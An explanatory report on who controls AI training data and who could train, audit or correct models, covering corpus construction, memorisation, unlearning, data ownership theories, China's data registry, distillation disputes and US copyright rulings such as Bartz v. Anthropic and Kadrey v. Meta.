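# Property, Trusts, Collective Licensing and Commons for AI Training Data: Who Could Train, Audit and Correct Frontier Models

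## What is training data, and who controls it now?

Training data is the material an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from. For the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, it consists mostly of text: web pages, books, scientific papers, computer code, conversations and, increasingly, text written by other models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which the US developer published for its model Claude Opus 5 under European Union (EU) rules, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and more than a billion images.

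Many people made that material, most of them without AI in mind, and the law has not settled whether they may refuse its use, charge for it or inspect the result. Lawyers, researchers and campaigners have proposed four main approaches: property rights, collective licensing, data trusts and commons. How much any of these could change depends on what a developer does with a piece of writing after obtaining it.

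### From a web page to a model's weights

Suppose a baker publishes an essay about sourdough on her own website. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, disclose little about what they would do with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the make-up of the data in one sentence, as a "proprietary mix" of public web information, public and private datasets and synthetic data. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, has documented every stage of the process for a smaller model, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures.

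First, a crawler, a program that follows links and copies pages, fetches the essay. The crawler often belongs to Common Crawl, an organisation that archives the web for anyone to use. The Olmo team started from 104 Common Crawl snapshots holding 252.6 billion documents. Software stripped out menus and page code, then removed spam, adult sites, texts of the wrong length and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents.

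Next the team removed duplicates, leaving 9.7 billion documents. Where several sites carried nearly the same text, it kept the most recently crawled copy, which may not be the author's own. The same page can also enter a training set through several collections. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on a small model for phones and similar devices, notes that three standard collections derive from Common Crawl. Removing duplicates within and across the model's sources cut 11.6% of the tokens.

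Classifiers then sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, which meant resemblance to a few collections of explanations, instructions and chatbot conversations. In one example the team gives, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. To set the balance between topics, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would score best on its tests. This considerably increased the share of science and software. Whether the sourdough essay was included, and how often it appeared in training, depended on choices like these, in which the baker had no part. The final mix came to 5.93 trillion tokens, 76% of them from Common Crawl. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), on a model trained with 20.7 trillion tokens, describes a sequence of extraction, filtering and deduplication much like Olmo's.

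The next stage is pre-training, in which the model reads the essay token by token and predicts each next token. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more probable. Olmo 3 then went through a shorter "mid-training" stage of 100 billion tokens, a little over half of which came from sources the team labels synthetic. These include question-and-answer sets built from Reddit posts and Wikipedia, so a person's writing can enter the training data both in its original form and as reworked by another model.

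Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. The Olmo team used examples of good answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens the behavior that succeeded. Anthropic uses this stage to try to instill the values described in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

### Why the essay cannot simply come out again

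The finished model contains no file that corresponds to the essay. Anything it learned from the essay is stored in the same weights as what it learned from billions of other pages.

Models do memorise some texts more or less whole. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that a model given 50 tokens from a book would continue with exactly the next 50. It counted any probability above 0.1% as extraction. Reaching that threshold takes an average probability of about 87% per token, which a model hardly ever achieves on text it has not memorised. Across 200 books and 14 models with downloadable weights, most models had not memorised most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first *Harry Potter* book almost entirely. Because a model can hold a near-copy of one work and nothing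 recognisable of another, a general statement that models "store" or "do not store" their training data will be wrong about some works.

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defends a strict test for whether a model has unlearned something like the essay. The altered model must be indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one trained from scratch on the same data without the part to be forgotten. A model that only refuses to talk about sourdough fails this test, because the essay still influences its weights. A model that passes might still describe sourdough well, having learnt about it from other bakers. Skills are a harder case. If a developer trains a model on someone's mathematical reasoning without permission, blocking those particular problems leaves in place any general ability the model gained from them.

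Retraining would meet the test, but *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, calls even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of weights. Training Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, including 47 days for the base model. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million, and frontier models cost far more. The timing of an objection therefore matters a great deal, because leaving the essay out before collection costs almost nothing, while nobody will rebuild a trained model to remove one page.

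### The kinds of training data

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on training-data summaries sorts sources by how the developer got them: public datasets, private datasets, scraped pages, user data and synthetic data. Sorting them by who produced the data, and on what terms, is more useful for determining who has a say over it.

| Kind | What it is | Law that bears on it most |
|---|---|---|
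| Scraped works | Text, images and code copied from websites | Copyright; the website's terms of use |
| Personal data | Information about an identifiable person, wherever it appears | Data protection law |
| Human feedback | Rankings, corrections and sample answers from paid workers | Contracts with workers or the platforms that engage them |
| Synthetic data | Text or images that another model produced | That model's licence or terms of service |
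| Interaction data | What people type, upload and rate while using a product | The developer's terms and privacy policy; data protection law |

The kinds overlap. The baker's essay is a copyright work, and if she mentions her daughter's allergy it is also sensitive personal data. Developers usually train a single model on all five kinds. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 lists public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, crawled pages, user chats, synthetic data and some "acquired physical texts". The model's system card describes crowd workers who choose between answers and try to provoke bad ones.

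### What existing law gives each side

Copyright covers more of the web than any other legal control. It does not protect facts or information as such, but Kretschmer, Margoni and Oruç (2024), in *Copyright Law and the Lifecycle of Machine Learning Models*, point out that it protects almost everything developers use to build a training collection, and that any digital copy, even a temporary one, may infringe. Developers therefore rely on exceptions. The main one in the United States is fair use, and courts are still deciding how far it covers AI training. EU law has a text and data mining exception that permits copying for automated analysis, for any purpose, unless the rightsholder has opted out.

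In practice, an opt-out is often a robots.txt file, in which a website's operator lists what crawlers should leave alone. Anthropic has committed to respecting such instructions "where appropriate". But each site's operator controls only that site's file, so if another site has copied the sourdough essay, the baker's own robots.txt does not cover the copy.

Data protection law protects the people whom data describes, rather than its authors. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights to see, correct, erase and move their data and to object to its use, and a developer needs a legal basis, such as consent or a "legitimate interest", to process personal data. These rights give people control over their data, but not ownership; Quartz, in an overview of the field, found no jurisdiction that gives people property in their personal data. How far legitimate interest covers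 AI training is in dispute. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes a plan to let companies rely on legitimate interest for training, subject to conditions. EU member states opposed the relevant article in April 2026, and in May Euronews (2026) still expected the article to be one of the main points of debate. California's privacy statute, the strongest in the United States, excludes most information that is already public, so it offers little protection against scraping.

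Developers fill some of these gaps with their own rules. The Olmo team, for example, had to decide how to handle names, employers and account details in a collection of academic PDFs. It kept types of document meant for the public, such as conference papers, and removed others, such as bank statements. The rule seems sensible, but the team had no other party to negotiate it with.

Contracts matter most for data that never appears on the open web. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines the May 2025 privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, some kept the chats indefinitely, and OpenAI's rules were spread across at least six documents. Anthropic's 2026 summary limits this training to users who send feedback or otherwise choose to allow it. The same companies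 also use contracts to restrict how others use their models' output. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes an Anthropic notice that using Claude to develop competing models breaks its terms of service. The conditions on a model's output can be stricter than those on the web pages it derives from. The Olmo team found a useful set of mathematics texts that Meta's Llama had rewritten, but made its own version with a different model because Llama's licence applied to the set.

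Trade secrecy covers the whole collection once the developer has assembled it. When California passed a law requiring developers to publish a summary of their datasets, Elon Musk's xAI sued, arguing that such datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The court declined to suspend the law, and xAI has appealed.

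Copyright, data protection, secrecy and contract together leave most decisions to the developer. Copyright and data protection give rights to individuals, who can use them only if they know that a developer holds their material. Secrecy makes that hard to find out, and by the time they do, the model may already exist. Even a timely refusal would have little effect. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) observe in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* that one person who withholds data has effectively no bargaining power, since a few data points make no significant difference to a model. Contract terms could in principle correct this, but the developer drafts them.

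Owners of large collections, by contrast, can make deals with AI developers. By 2024 OpenAI had signed deals with the Associated Press, Shutterstock and the publisher Axel Springer, and Google was reportedly paying Reddit $60 million a year, according to the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit. Reddit's users, who had written the posts, shut off many of its biggest forums in 2023 to protest the plan to open their conversations to AI developers, but the deal went ahead.

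### Who would hold the right to say no

Each of the four arrangements would put the power of refusal in different hands.

A *property right* would let the individual author, or the person whom the data describes, decide for their own benefit whether the data may be used for training. They could also sell the right, and a publisher or platform that bought it would then decide in its own interest.

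Under *collective licensing*, a collective management organisation negotiates for many rightsholders and distributes the fees among them. An extended collective licence also covers rightsholders who never joined, unless they opt out. Under a statutory licence, rightsholders cannot refuse the use but have a right to payment.

In a *data trust*, independent trustees manage data, or rights over data, for a group of beneficiaries. The trustees usually owe the beneficiaries a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of undivided loyalty. Chan and colleagues propose a national trust that would gather web data and human feedback, license both to commercial developers and claim a share of the developers' revenue for the public.

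In a *data commons*, a community governs a shared resource under agreed rules and can exclude anyone who won't follow them. Chan and colleagues use "digital commons" more broadly, for all of humanity's cultural and intellectual work in digital form. Much of that work has no community that can exclude anyone.

### The powers to train, to audit and to correct

The power to train is the ability, in law and in practice, to assemble enough data to build a frontier model. Anyone who can withhold data that a developer cannot replace shares this power. The power to audit is the ability of people outside the team that built a model to examine the model or its data closely enough to test the developer's claims. Published summaries do not provide enough detail for this. The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gave Anthropic's summary about 36 out of 100 for transparency on public datasets.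 The power to correct is the ability to have a trained model changed because something in its data was unlawful, false or harmful, through unlearning, retraining or disgorgement (an order to delete the model).

These powers matter for alignment, the degree to which a model reliably does what its developers, users and the public can justifiably want of it, because the choice of data shapes behaviour as well as knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes how filtering hazardous material out of pre-training data built in safeguards that are hard to remove later. At present the developer chooses the filters, writes the instructions for the people who rate answers, and decides which faults to fix. If its judgement is poor, or its interests differ from the public's, outsiders have few ways to notice and fewer to act. Spreading these powers more widely could help, but it could also do damage. Rightsholders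 might withdraw the most careful writing, and a licensing body that cares mainly about fees has no particular reason to consider how the model will behave.

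## What would it mean to own training data?

Ownership is a bundle of legal rights to use a thing, stop others from using it, sell it, and sue people who interfere with it. Applied to training data, the word covers three separate claims.

The oldest is an *author's copyright*. The baker from the previous section owns the copyright in her sourdough essay from the moment she writes it. She can license or sell it, but courts are still deciding whether she can forbid training on the essay.

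*Ownership of personal data* exists only as a proposal. It would give people a right they could sell in facts about themselves, such as where they drive or what they buy. European law leans against this. According to Quartz, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, holds that personal data is not a "tradeable commodity" and that nobody can waive their fundamental rights. The GDPR's right to move data between companies also covers only data the person supplied. If Instagram's software infers from a user's posts that they are likely to have depression, the user cannot transfer that inference to another company.

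A *company's claim* covers the collection it has assembled or the text its model produces. Secrecy and contract protect the collection, but copyright does little to protect the output, at least in the United States. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Copyright Office regards anything made by prompting alone as uncopyrightable, although a Beijing court has protected an image whose maker had prompted and adjusted the tool at length.

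All three claims can apply to one forum post. If the baker posts on a forum about her daughter's allergy, the wording is hers, the allergy is a fact about her daughter, and the forum's operator will claim the archive. A law that let "the owner" decide about training would first have to choose between the baker, her daughter and the operator.

Two theories dominate American arguments for authors' rights, and *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, applies both to social media posts. Under John Locke's labour theory, people earn a claim to what they work on, so a developer wrongs the people who made the posts by training on them without paying. Under the legal scholar Margaret Radin's personhood theory, some possessions are so central to a person that the law should protect them strongly. On that view, training on posts without consent is wrong even if the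 developer pays.

Both theories have gaps. Locke was writing about physical necessities, which one person can't take without depriving another, but an author whose essay is copied still has the essay. His theory also helps developers, who put labour into selecting and cleaning what they collect. The scholars Oren Bracha and Talha Syed argue that if a work expresses its author's personality, that only justifies keeping others from interfering in its making, not letting the author control its use after publication. The note replies that creators' repugnance at AI training justifies a right to exclude it. But authors also find hostile reviews and parodies repugnant, and copyright law often permits those.

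### A right to refuse or a right to be paid

In 1972 Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed drew a distinction between property rules and liability rules that lawyers still use. Under a *property rule*, nobody may take a thing unless its owner agrees to a price. Under a *liability rule*, anyone may take it but must pay a price set by a court or agency. A stranger cannot move into a house without the owner's consent, even if he pays a fair rent, but the state can build a road through the garden if it pays market value. Calabresi and Melamed added a third category, *inalienable* rights, such as the vote, which their holders cannot sell.

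Suppose a developer wants a corpus of a million essays, each by a different author. Under a property rule, it must find every author, ask permission and agree terms. If that takes $20 of effort per author, the effort alone costs $20 million, about seven times what the Allen Institute spent on training Olmo 3. Many authors would be impossible to find. In LAION-5B, a very large public image dataset, fewer than one item in a thousand carries licence information, according to Cooper and Martens's team.

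A developer can still train a model if some authors refuse. If the authors of 900,000 essays out of a million agree, the developer can use those and leave out the rest. A railway company needs every field on its route, so the last farmer to sell can demand a very high price. An essayist who holds out has no such bargaining power, because one essay makes no measurable difference to a model.

Vetoes do multiply when several people own a single item. If a forum thread has 20 contributors and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all 20 agree is only 12%. The legal scholar Michael Heller called this kind of problem the tragedy of the anticommons, in which a valuable resource lies idle because so many people can block its use. The objection is therefore strong for threads, group recordings and shared medical histories, but weak for a corpus of separate works. The larger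 worry for such a corpus is that works with a clear licence are unlikely to be representative of everything people have written.

Under a liability rule, the developer can use all million essays without asking anyone, and the difficulty becomes the price. A $10 million fund would pay each author $10, less the cost of finding them. At frontier scale, a developer that paid $1 billion for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and divided the money by length would pay 15 cents for an essay of 1,500 tokens. The *Texas Law Review* note considers a US levy on home recording equipment as a precedent but finds the situation reversed. That levy took money from a great many copiers and gave it to a fairly concentrated music industry, whereas AI training has a few copiers and an enormous number of rightsholders. According to the note, the numbers alone probably make individual payment unworkable. Collective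 and statutory licences are meant to get round this by pooling the claims.

The liability rule also takes away an author's right to refuse, which no payment can replace. A developer can train on the work of an author who would have refused any sum, as long as it pays compensation.

In practice, a property rule can turn into a liability rule without anyone deciding that it should. If a developer trains on a work without permission, the author finds out two years later, and the court awards damages but leaves the model in place, the author has had only a right to be paid.

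### Why it matters who the owner is

The main economic argument for personal data ownership starts from the fact that data is *nonrival*, meaning any number of firms can use the same records at once without using them up. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) models which owner would spread data most usefully. Its running example is self-driving cars. Every trip produces data that makes later trips better, and Tesla could learn from Waymo's trips as well as its own.

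In the model, a firm's output equals its labour multiplied by its data raised to the power 0.06, so doubling the data raises output by about 4%. The data available to each firm is

*D* = [*αx* + (1 − *α*)*x̃N*] *Y*

where *Y* is the data that one firm's customers generate, *N* is the number of firms, *x* is the share of its own data that the firm uses, *x̃* is the share of other firms' data that it can get, and *α* is the weight on its own data. With many firms, the term containing *N* swamps the other. Almost all the benefit of data therefore depends on *x̃*, on how much of it circulates.

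The result depends on three assumptions. The first is that people dislike having their data used, and that sharing all of it with every firm would feel like losing 10% of their consumption. The second is that firms fear being driven out of business by rivals who get their data. The third is that consumers cannot commit to selling to only one firm. If they could, the parties could reach the same outcome by bargaining, whoever owned the data at the start.

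| Who owns the data | Share of own data a firm uses | Share of other firms' data it gets | Welfare, as % of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal planner | 56% | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers | 49% | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms | 100% | 13% | 92.5% |
| Firms, with data sales banned | 100% | 0% | 39.6% |

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms that own data overuse it themselves and withhold it from others, while consumers who own it weigh their privacy against the price and sell to everyone. When Jones and Tonetti varied the strength of the privacy and displacement effects, firm ownership did better only where firms had little fear of displacement and people cared a great deal about privacy, and then by less than 1%. They present the figures as illustrations, not estimates for any real economy. They also leave out some harms, such as insurers using data to turn away people in poor health.

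Much of this may not apply to AI training. In Jones and Tonetti's model, from *Consumers should own their data*, an intermediary buys data from its owners, pools it and resells it at no profit. Consumers spend nothing on finding buyers or reading contracts, so the model leaves out the difficulty of dealing with a million owners. It also assumes that owners can't promise a buyer exclusive access, which is wrong for the owners who matter most to developers. A driver may be unable to promise Tesla that nobody else will get her data, but a news publisher can make that promise to an AI company, and some large AI companies have signed exclusive deals. A publisher with a property right may hoard its data just as firms do in the model.

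Jones and Tonetti also have a different starting point, data that companies keep to themselves, such as driving records and hospital scans. Their reasoning extends naturally to chatbot conversations. Giving ownership of such data to the people it concerns could widen its use. Any developer with a crawler can already collect public web pages, so a new right to refuse could only narrow their use. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous?* makes the related criticism that the conclusions depend on how the model defines data and rivalry.

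### Data as labour

A related proposal treats the people who supply data as workers. Jones and Tonetti credit it to a 2018 article by Imanol Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues and to Eric Posner and Glen Weyl's book *Radical Markets*, published the same year. Its premise is that technology companies depend on data and may pay the people who provide it too little, perhaps because they have market power. The obvious reply is that users already receive free search, email and chatbots in exchange. Whether these services are fair compensation depends on how much competition the companies face, and users with no alternative cannot test whether the exchange is fair.

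A wage claim doesn't require a property right. Car workers can bargain over wages without owning the cars, because their employer needs them again tomorrow and they can stop work together. The case for wages therefore suits people who rate a model's answers, and perhaps users whose conversations a developer wants month after month. It does little for someone whose essay a crawler copied years ago, because they have no further labour to withhold.

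### The case against owning personal data

Daniel Solove, a US privacy scholar, has argued against treating personal data as property for more than twenty years. His first objection in *Privacy as Property?* is that owners can sell. Companies write the terms of service, so they would require people to transfer ownership of their data in order to use the service. Where privacy law now lets people delete their data or withdraw consent, companies cannot make them sign away those rights, but a sale might extinguish them. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, making personal data property would replace an inalienable right with one that can be sold.

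Social media users, for example, own the copyright in what they write, but platforms such as Reddit obtain broad licences to it through their standard terms.

Defenders of ownership can reply that the law often limits what a buyer gets. The owner of a historic house may not knock it down, and an easement lets a neighbour keep crossing a field after it is sold. Solove considers both analogies and answers that personal data would need so many such restrictions that the restrictions would provide the protection and ownership would add little.

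Solove's second main objection is that people cannot price their data well. Each disclosure seems trivial when a person makes it, but a company that combines hundreds of them can learn a great deal, and neither side knows how the data will be used in future. People who posted family photographs in 2010 could not have set a price that accounted for image generators. In Jones and Tonetti's model, by contrast, consumers know exactly what their privacy is worth to them. As evidence that a small reward overcomes concern about privacy, Jones and Tonetti cite an experiment in which most of the MIT students surveyed were willing to hand over the email addresses of three close friends for a free pizza. The experiment supports Solove's objection at least as well, since the students were trading their friends' information. Licences that expire would let people correct a bad price, but a model would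 keep what it had learned from the data before the licence expired.

Joint creation is another problem. If Jack sells Jill a copy of *War and Peace*, the fact of the sale is about both of them, and Solove sees no clear way to decide who owns it. Courts have sometimes given the value of data to whoever collected it. In a 1995 Illinois case, American Express cardholders sued over the sale of their names to merchants. The court rejected the claim, reasoning that a single name was worth almost nothing and that the company had created the value by sorting the names into lists. An AI developer could similarly argue that a single web page is worth almost nothing and that the developer created the value by assembling many pages into a training set.

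Solove's last objection is the hardest to answer with an individual right. Companies use some people's data to make predictions about others, so a person who never sells their data still faces decisions from a model that learned from people like them. Solove prefers rules that protect people against risk and harm, much as consumer law does, although the objection could also support a right held by a group, as in a trust or a commons. Kamp's *From property to power* also rejects ownership in favour of governance rules. Either approach would leave training decisions with the developer unless a regulator stepped in, which is a real drawback for anyone who does not want to take part.

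These objections are weaker against copyright. An essay usually has one author and a fixed text, and licences for such works already have a market price, even if nobody foresaw this use.

### China's registry of data rights

China has built something close to a working property system for data by dividing up the rights instead of naming an owner. A 2022 policy, the Data Twenty Measures, separates the right to hold data, the right to process and use it, and the right to operate it, which means selling products and services based on it (Huang, Fan and Song, 2026, *Data as Intellectual Property*).

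In *数据也有“身份证”了*, the state broadcaster CCTV News (央视新闻, 2026) gives the example of a carmaker that lawfully collects records of its production and parts purchases. The carmaker has all three rights. If it lets a bank study the records before making a loan, the bank gets a right to use them, and if it authorises a broker to sell them, the broker gets a right to operate them. Several parties can hold the right of use at once, which suits a nonrival good better than a single title would. USCC's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a brief from a commission that advises the US Congress, compares the scheme to Chinese urban land, which the state owns and private parties lease.

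The National Data Administration issued trial guidelines for national registration in July 2026 and opened a central register on 11 September. Data exchanges in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen act as registrars. They review the data's source and the applicant's claim to it, publish the result, deal with objections and issue a certificate, which generally lasts five years. Registration is voluntary, and the rules exclude data from unlawful sources, according to Liu (刘, 2026), in *数据也可申请全国通用“身份证”了*. The register displayed 56 certificates on its first day. A month later, People's Daily (人民日报, 2026) reported in *全国统一的数据产权登记制度正式实施* that examiners still needed detailed standards for data that programs collect automatically from public sources and for data derived from other data. These categories include scraped pages and synthetic text, so the rules are least settled for the material that language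 models use most.

An older scheme gives some idea of how courts treat such certificates. China's intellectual property office has run regional registers for processed datasets since 2022, which had issued over 48,000 certificates by the end of 2025. The company DataTang registered a 1,505-hour speech corpus and released about 200 hours of it under a non-commercial licence. A rival put those 200 hours on its own website to attract users. The appeal court found that published recordings could not be a trade secret, but held the rival liable for unfair competition and upheld damages of 100,000 yuan, about $15,000. The court treated the certificate as evidence that DataTang had obtained the data lawfully. Huang and colleagues conclude from this and a similar case that registration eases the burden of proof but does not create a new exclusive right.

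The benefits go mainly to companies. In a 2025 survey of registrants in Zhejiang province, 92% were companies, and only 16% of respondents had used their registered data commercially, mostly in their own products. According to the USCC brief, the gains are likely, at least in the short run, to go to whoever collects or processes the data, not to the people whose activity generated it. The brief also finds that large technology companies are reluctant to share data that gives them an advantage, much as Jones and Tonetti's model predicts for firms. Pricing data has been hard even for professionals. In June 2026 the authorities stopped approving new data-backed securities, partly because of doubtful underwriting.

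### Who owns a model's answers?

Some of the firmest ownership-like claims are those AI developers make over their models' outputs. Contract terms like Anthropic's ban on building competing models are aimed at distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs.

A contract binds only those who agree to it. If a customer posts a model's answers on a public website and another laboratory scrapes them, that laboratory has not agreed to the developer's terms. A copyright owner could still sue, but a developer whose model's answers carry no copyright would need another legal ground.

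In September 2026 three US security agencies wrote about these outputs in the language of property. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting "proprietary functionalities and capabilities" from American models. The agencies describe billions of tokens taken over millions of exchanges since late 2024, partly through proxy services that hid where the requests came from. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to unauthorised access in breach of the companies' terms of use. That charge fits poorly for GPT-oss-20b, one of the models they list as distilled by Moonshot, because OpenAI had released it for anyone to download under a permissive licence.

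China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no legal basis. It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that Washington was applying a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The charge of a double standard has some merit beyond the dispute between the two governments. A developer that trains on the baker's essay without asking, then objects when a rival trains on its model's advice about sourdough, claims more control over its model's output than it allowed the baker over her essay. The developer could answer that the rival had accepted terms and evaded a regional block, whereas the baker put her essay where anyone could read it. That distinction is fair for an open page, but not for a website whose terms forbid scraping or a book behind a paywall.

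The two sides also differ in what they can do without going to court. The agencies advise American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. A developer can do this because every request passes through its servers. The baker has only her robots.txt file, which a crawler can ignore.

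## What have courts decided about training on copyrighted work?

Courts in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom have each ruled on part of this question, and their answers conflict. Most of the cases are American, and more are being filed. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counts eight new AI copyright suits in that month.

The main American rulings so far depend on whether the training was fair use. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. Under the first factor, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose rather than simply replacing the original. The factors have no fixed weights, and judges rule on the evidence the parties bring, so two developers that did much the same thing can get different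 results.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

In 2024 three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in San Francisco. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate collections, mainly Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Later it bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept both sets of files in a general library and used parts of that library for training.

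In his June 2025 ruling, Judge William Alsup treated training, scanning and downloading as separate uses. He found that the training was fair use and "exceedingly transformative", comparing the models to a reader who studies books to write something different. The authors objected that the models would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup answered that schoolchildren who learn to write well also produce competing books, and that copyright does not protect authors against that.

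He also found the scanning fair, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and destroyed, and the company did not distribute the scans. But Anthropic had kept the pirated copies whether or not it would ever train on them, and he ruled that planning to put some of them to a fair use later did not excuse taking them. Buying the same book later would not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages.

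The ruling is narrower than "training is fair use". The authors did not claim that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had ever given a user a passage from their books, and Alsup wrote that such a claim would have made this a different case. He also assumed, without deciding, that the models retained compressed copies of the books.

If other courts follow Alsup, an author can neither refuse training nor charge for it as long as the developer buys a copy, so she earns only the royalty on that sale. The baker with the sourdough essay would earn no royalty, because she put it online for free. Alsup did not have to decide whether a crawler that copies a free web page has acquired it lawfully.

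### The Bartz settlement

Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated copies, and in July 2025 Alsup let the three writers represent the owners of other books in LibGen and PiLiMi. US law allows damages of $200 to $150,000 per work without proof of loss. For the 482,460 works eventually listed, the usual minimum of $750 would have been about $360 million in total, and the maximum about $72 billion. The two sides agreed to settle for $1.5 billion in August 2025.

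Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per work, before fees and costs. The lawyers asked for 20% of the fund, then 12.5%. The judge gave them just under 6.8%, or $101.6 million, because she reasoned that anything near their request would be a windfall for the hours they worked. After fees and expenses, about $1.38 billion remains, or roughly $2,850 for each listed work. Authors and publishers divide that by a default split or as their contracts provide.

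By April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. Only 350 valid opt-outs arrived on time, covering 1,802 works. The high claims rate shows that owners would accept $3,000 for copying that had already happened. It is weak evidence of what they would have charged for permission, or whether they would have given it.

The settlement also gives an actual figure for the cost of finding rightsholders, which the previous section had to assume. The administrator gathered addresses from the Authors Guild, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office and commercial databases, and sent notices to nearly 595,000 potential claimants. Its estimated bill of $15 million comes to about $31 per work. These were easy cases because every book on the list had an ISBN or Amazon product number and a US copyright registration made within five years of publication, while web pages seldom have either.

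Some owners still missed the deadline to withdraw, including two co-authors, Esquivel and Castells, who heard about the case too late. Esquivel lives in Mexico, speaks Spanish and said nobody had provided a translation of the notice; she also suffered a stroke. The judge let both withdraw late but refused to do the same for an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills who had received several mailings. Everyone else on the list who did nothing is bound, whether or not they read the notice.

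In return, owners released Anthropic only from claims over the pirating and copying of their listed works before 25 August 2025. They kept any claims over later copying and over what the models write, past or future. Owners of unlisted books gave up nothing. The settlement therefore does not license training, and a developer that wanted to keep using the same books would need another legal basis, such as buying and scanning them.

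Anthropic must destroy the files it took from LibGen and PiLiMi and any copies made from them, except what the law requires it to preserve. It does not have to change any model. Several objectors also asked for deletion of the models, credit to sources in Claude's answers, a licensing scheme and an end to training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín replied that these requests went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. She also noted Anthropic's statement that no part of either dataset was in the training corpus of any model it had released commercially. If that is right, deleting those models would have been an odd remedy for these downloads. The statement does not cover Books3, a third pirated collection that Anthropic had downloaded and that Alsup left out of the class. Appeals against the approval followed.

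### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same courthouse, also ruled for a developer but disagreed with much of Alsup's reasoning. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, had sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had tried to license books but learned that authors, not publishers, often held the right to license them for AI training. Meta then downloaded the books from pirate sites.

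The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected both arguments. Meta's expert, using prompts designed to draw out memorised text, could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of their books. Chhabria thought the argument about fees was circular, because every fair use deprives an owner of a fee that the owner could charge if the use were not fair.

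He then described an argument he thought could win, *market dilution*. A model trained on novels can generate enormous numbers of new ones at almost no cost. These can draw readers away from the writers whose books were used for training, even if they don't copy a sentence from those books. On this theory, the harm counts under the fourth factor because the developer copied the originals to build the model that floods their market. Chhabria called Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren inapt because no child can produce competing works on that scale. He expected the effect to vary. Readers who want a particular famous novelist will probably not accept a substitute, but a new writer of romances or spy stories might never get noticed.

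Meta won because the thirteen authors had barely raised the point and offered no evidence for it, while Meta had evidence that Llama had not reduced their sales. Chhabria stressed that the ruling did not make Meta's conduct lawful in general, and wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Because the case was not a class action, the ruling binds only those thirteen. It also left open a separate claim that Meta had uploaded pirated books to others while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

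Chhabria's opinion did not resolve a weakness in the market dilution theory. Copyright has traditionally protected authors against copies, not against new books in the same genre. If a model's spy novels infringe nothing, it is not obvious why the author of another spy novel should be able to stop them. Causation is also hard to show, because leaving one author's books out of the training set would not have reduced the number of competing books. The usual answer is that courts applying the fourth fair use factor consider what would happen if everybody copied as the defendant did, and a model trained on no novels would presumably write much worse ones. A court that accepts this answer will need evidence about whole markets, which individual authors can rarely afford to gather.

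### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

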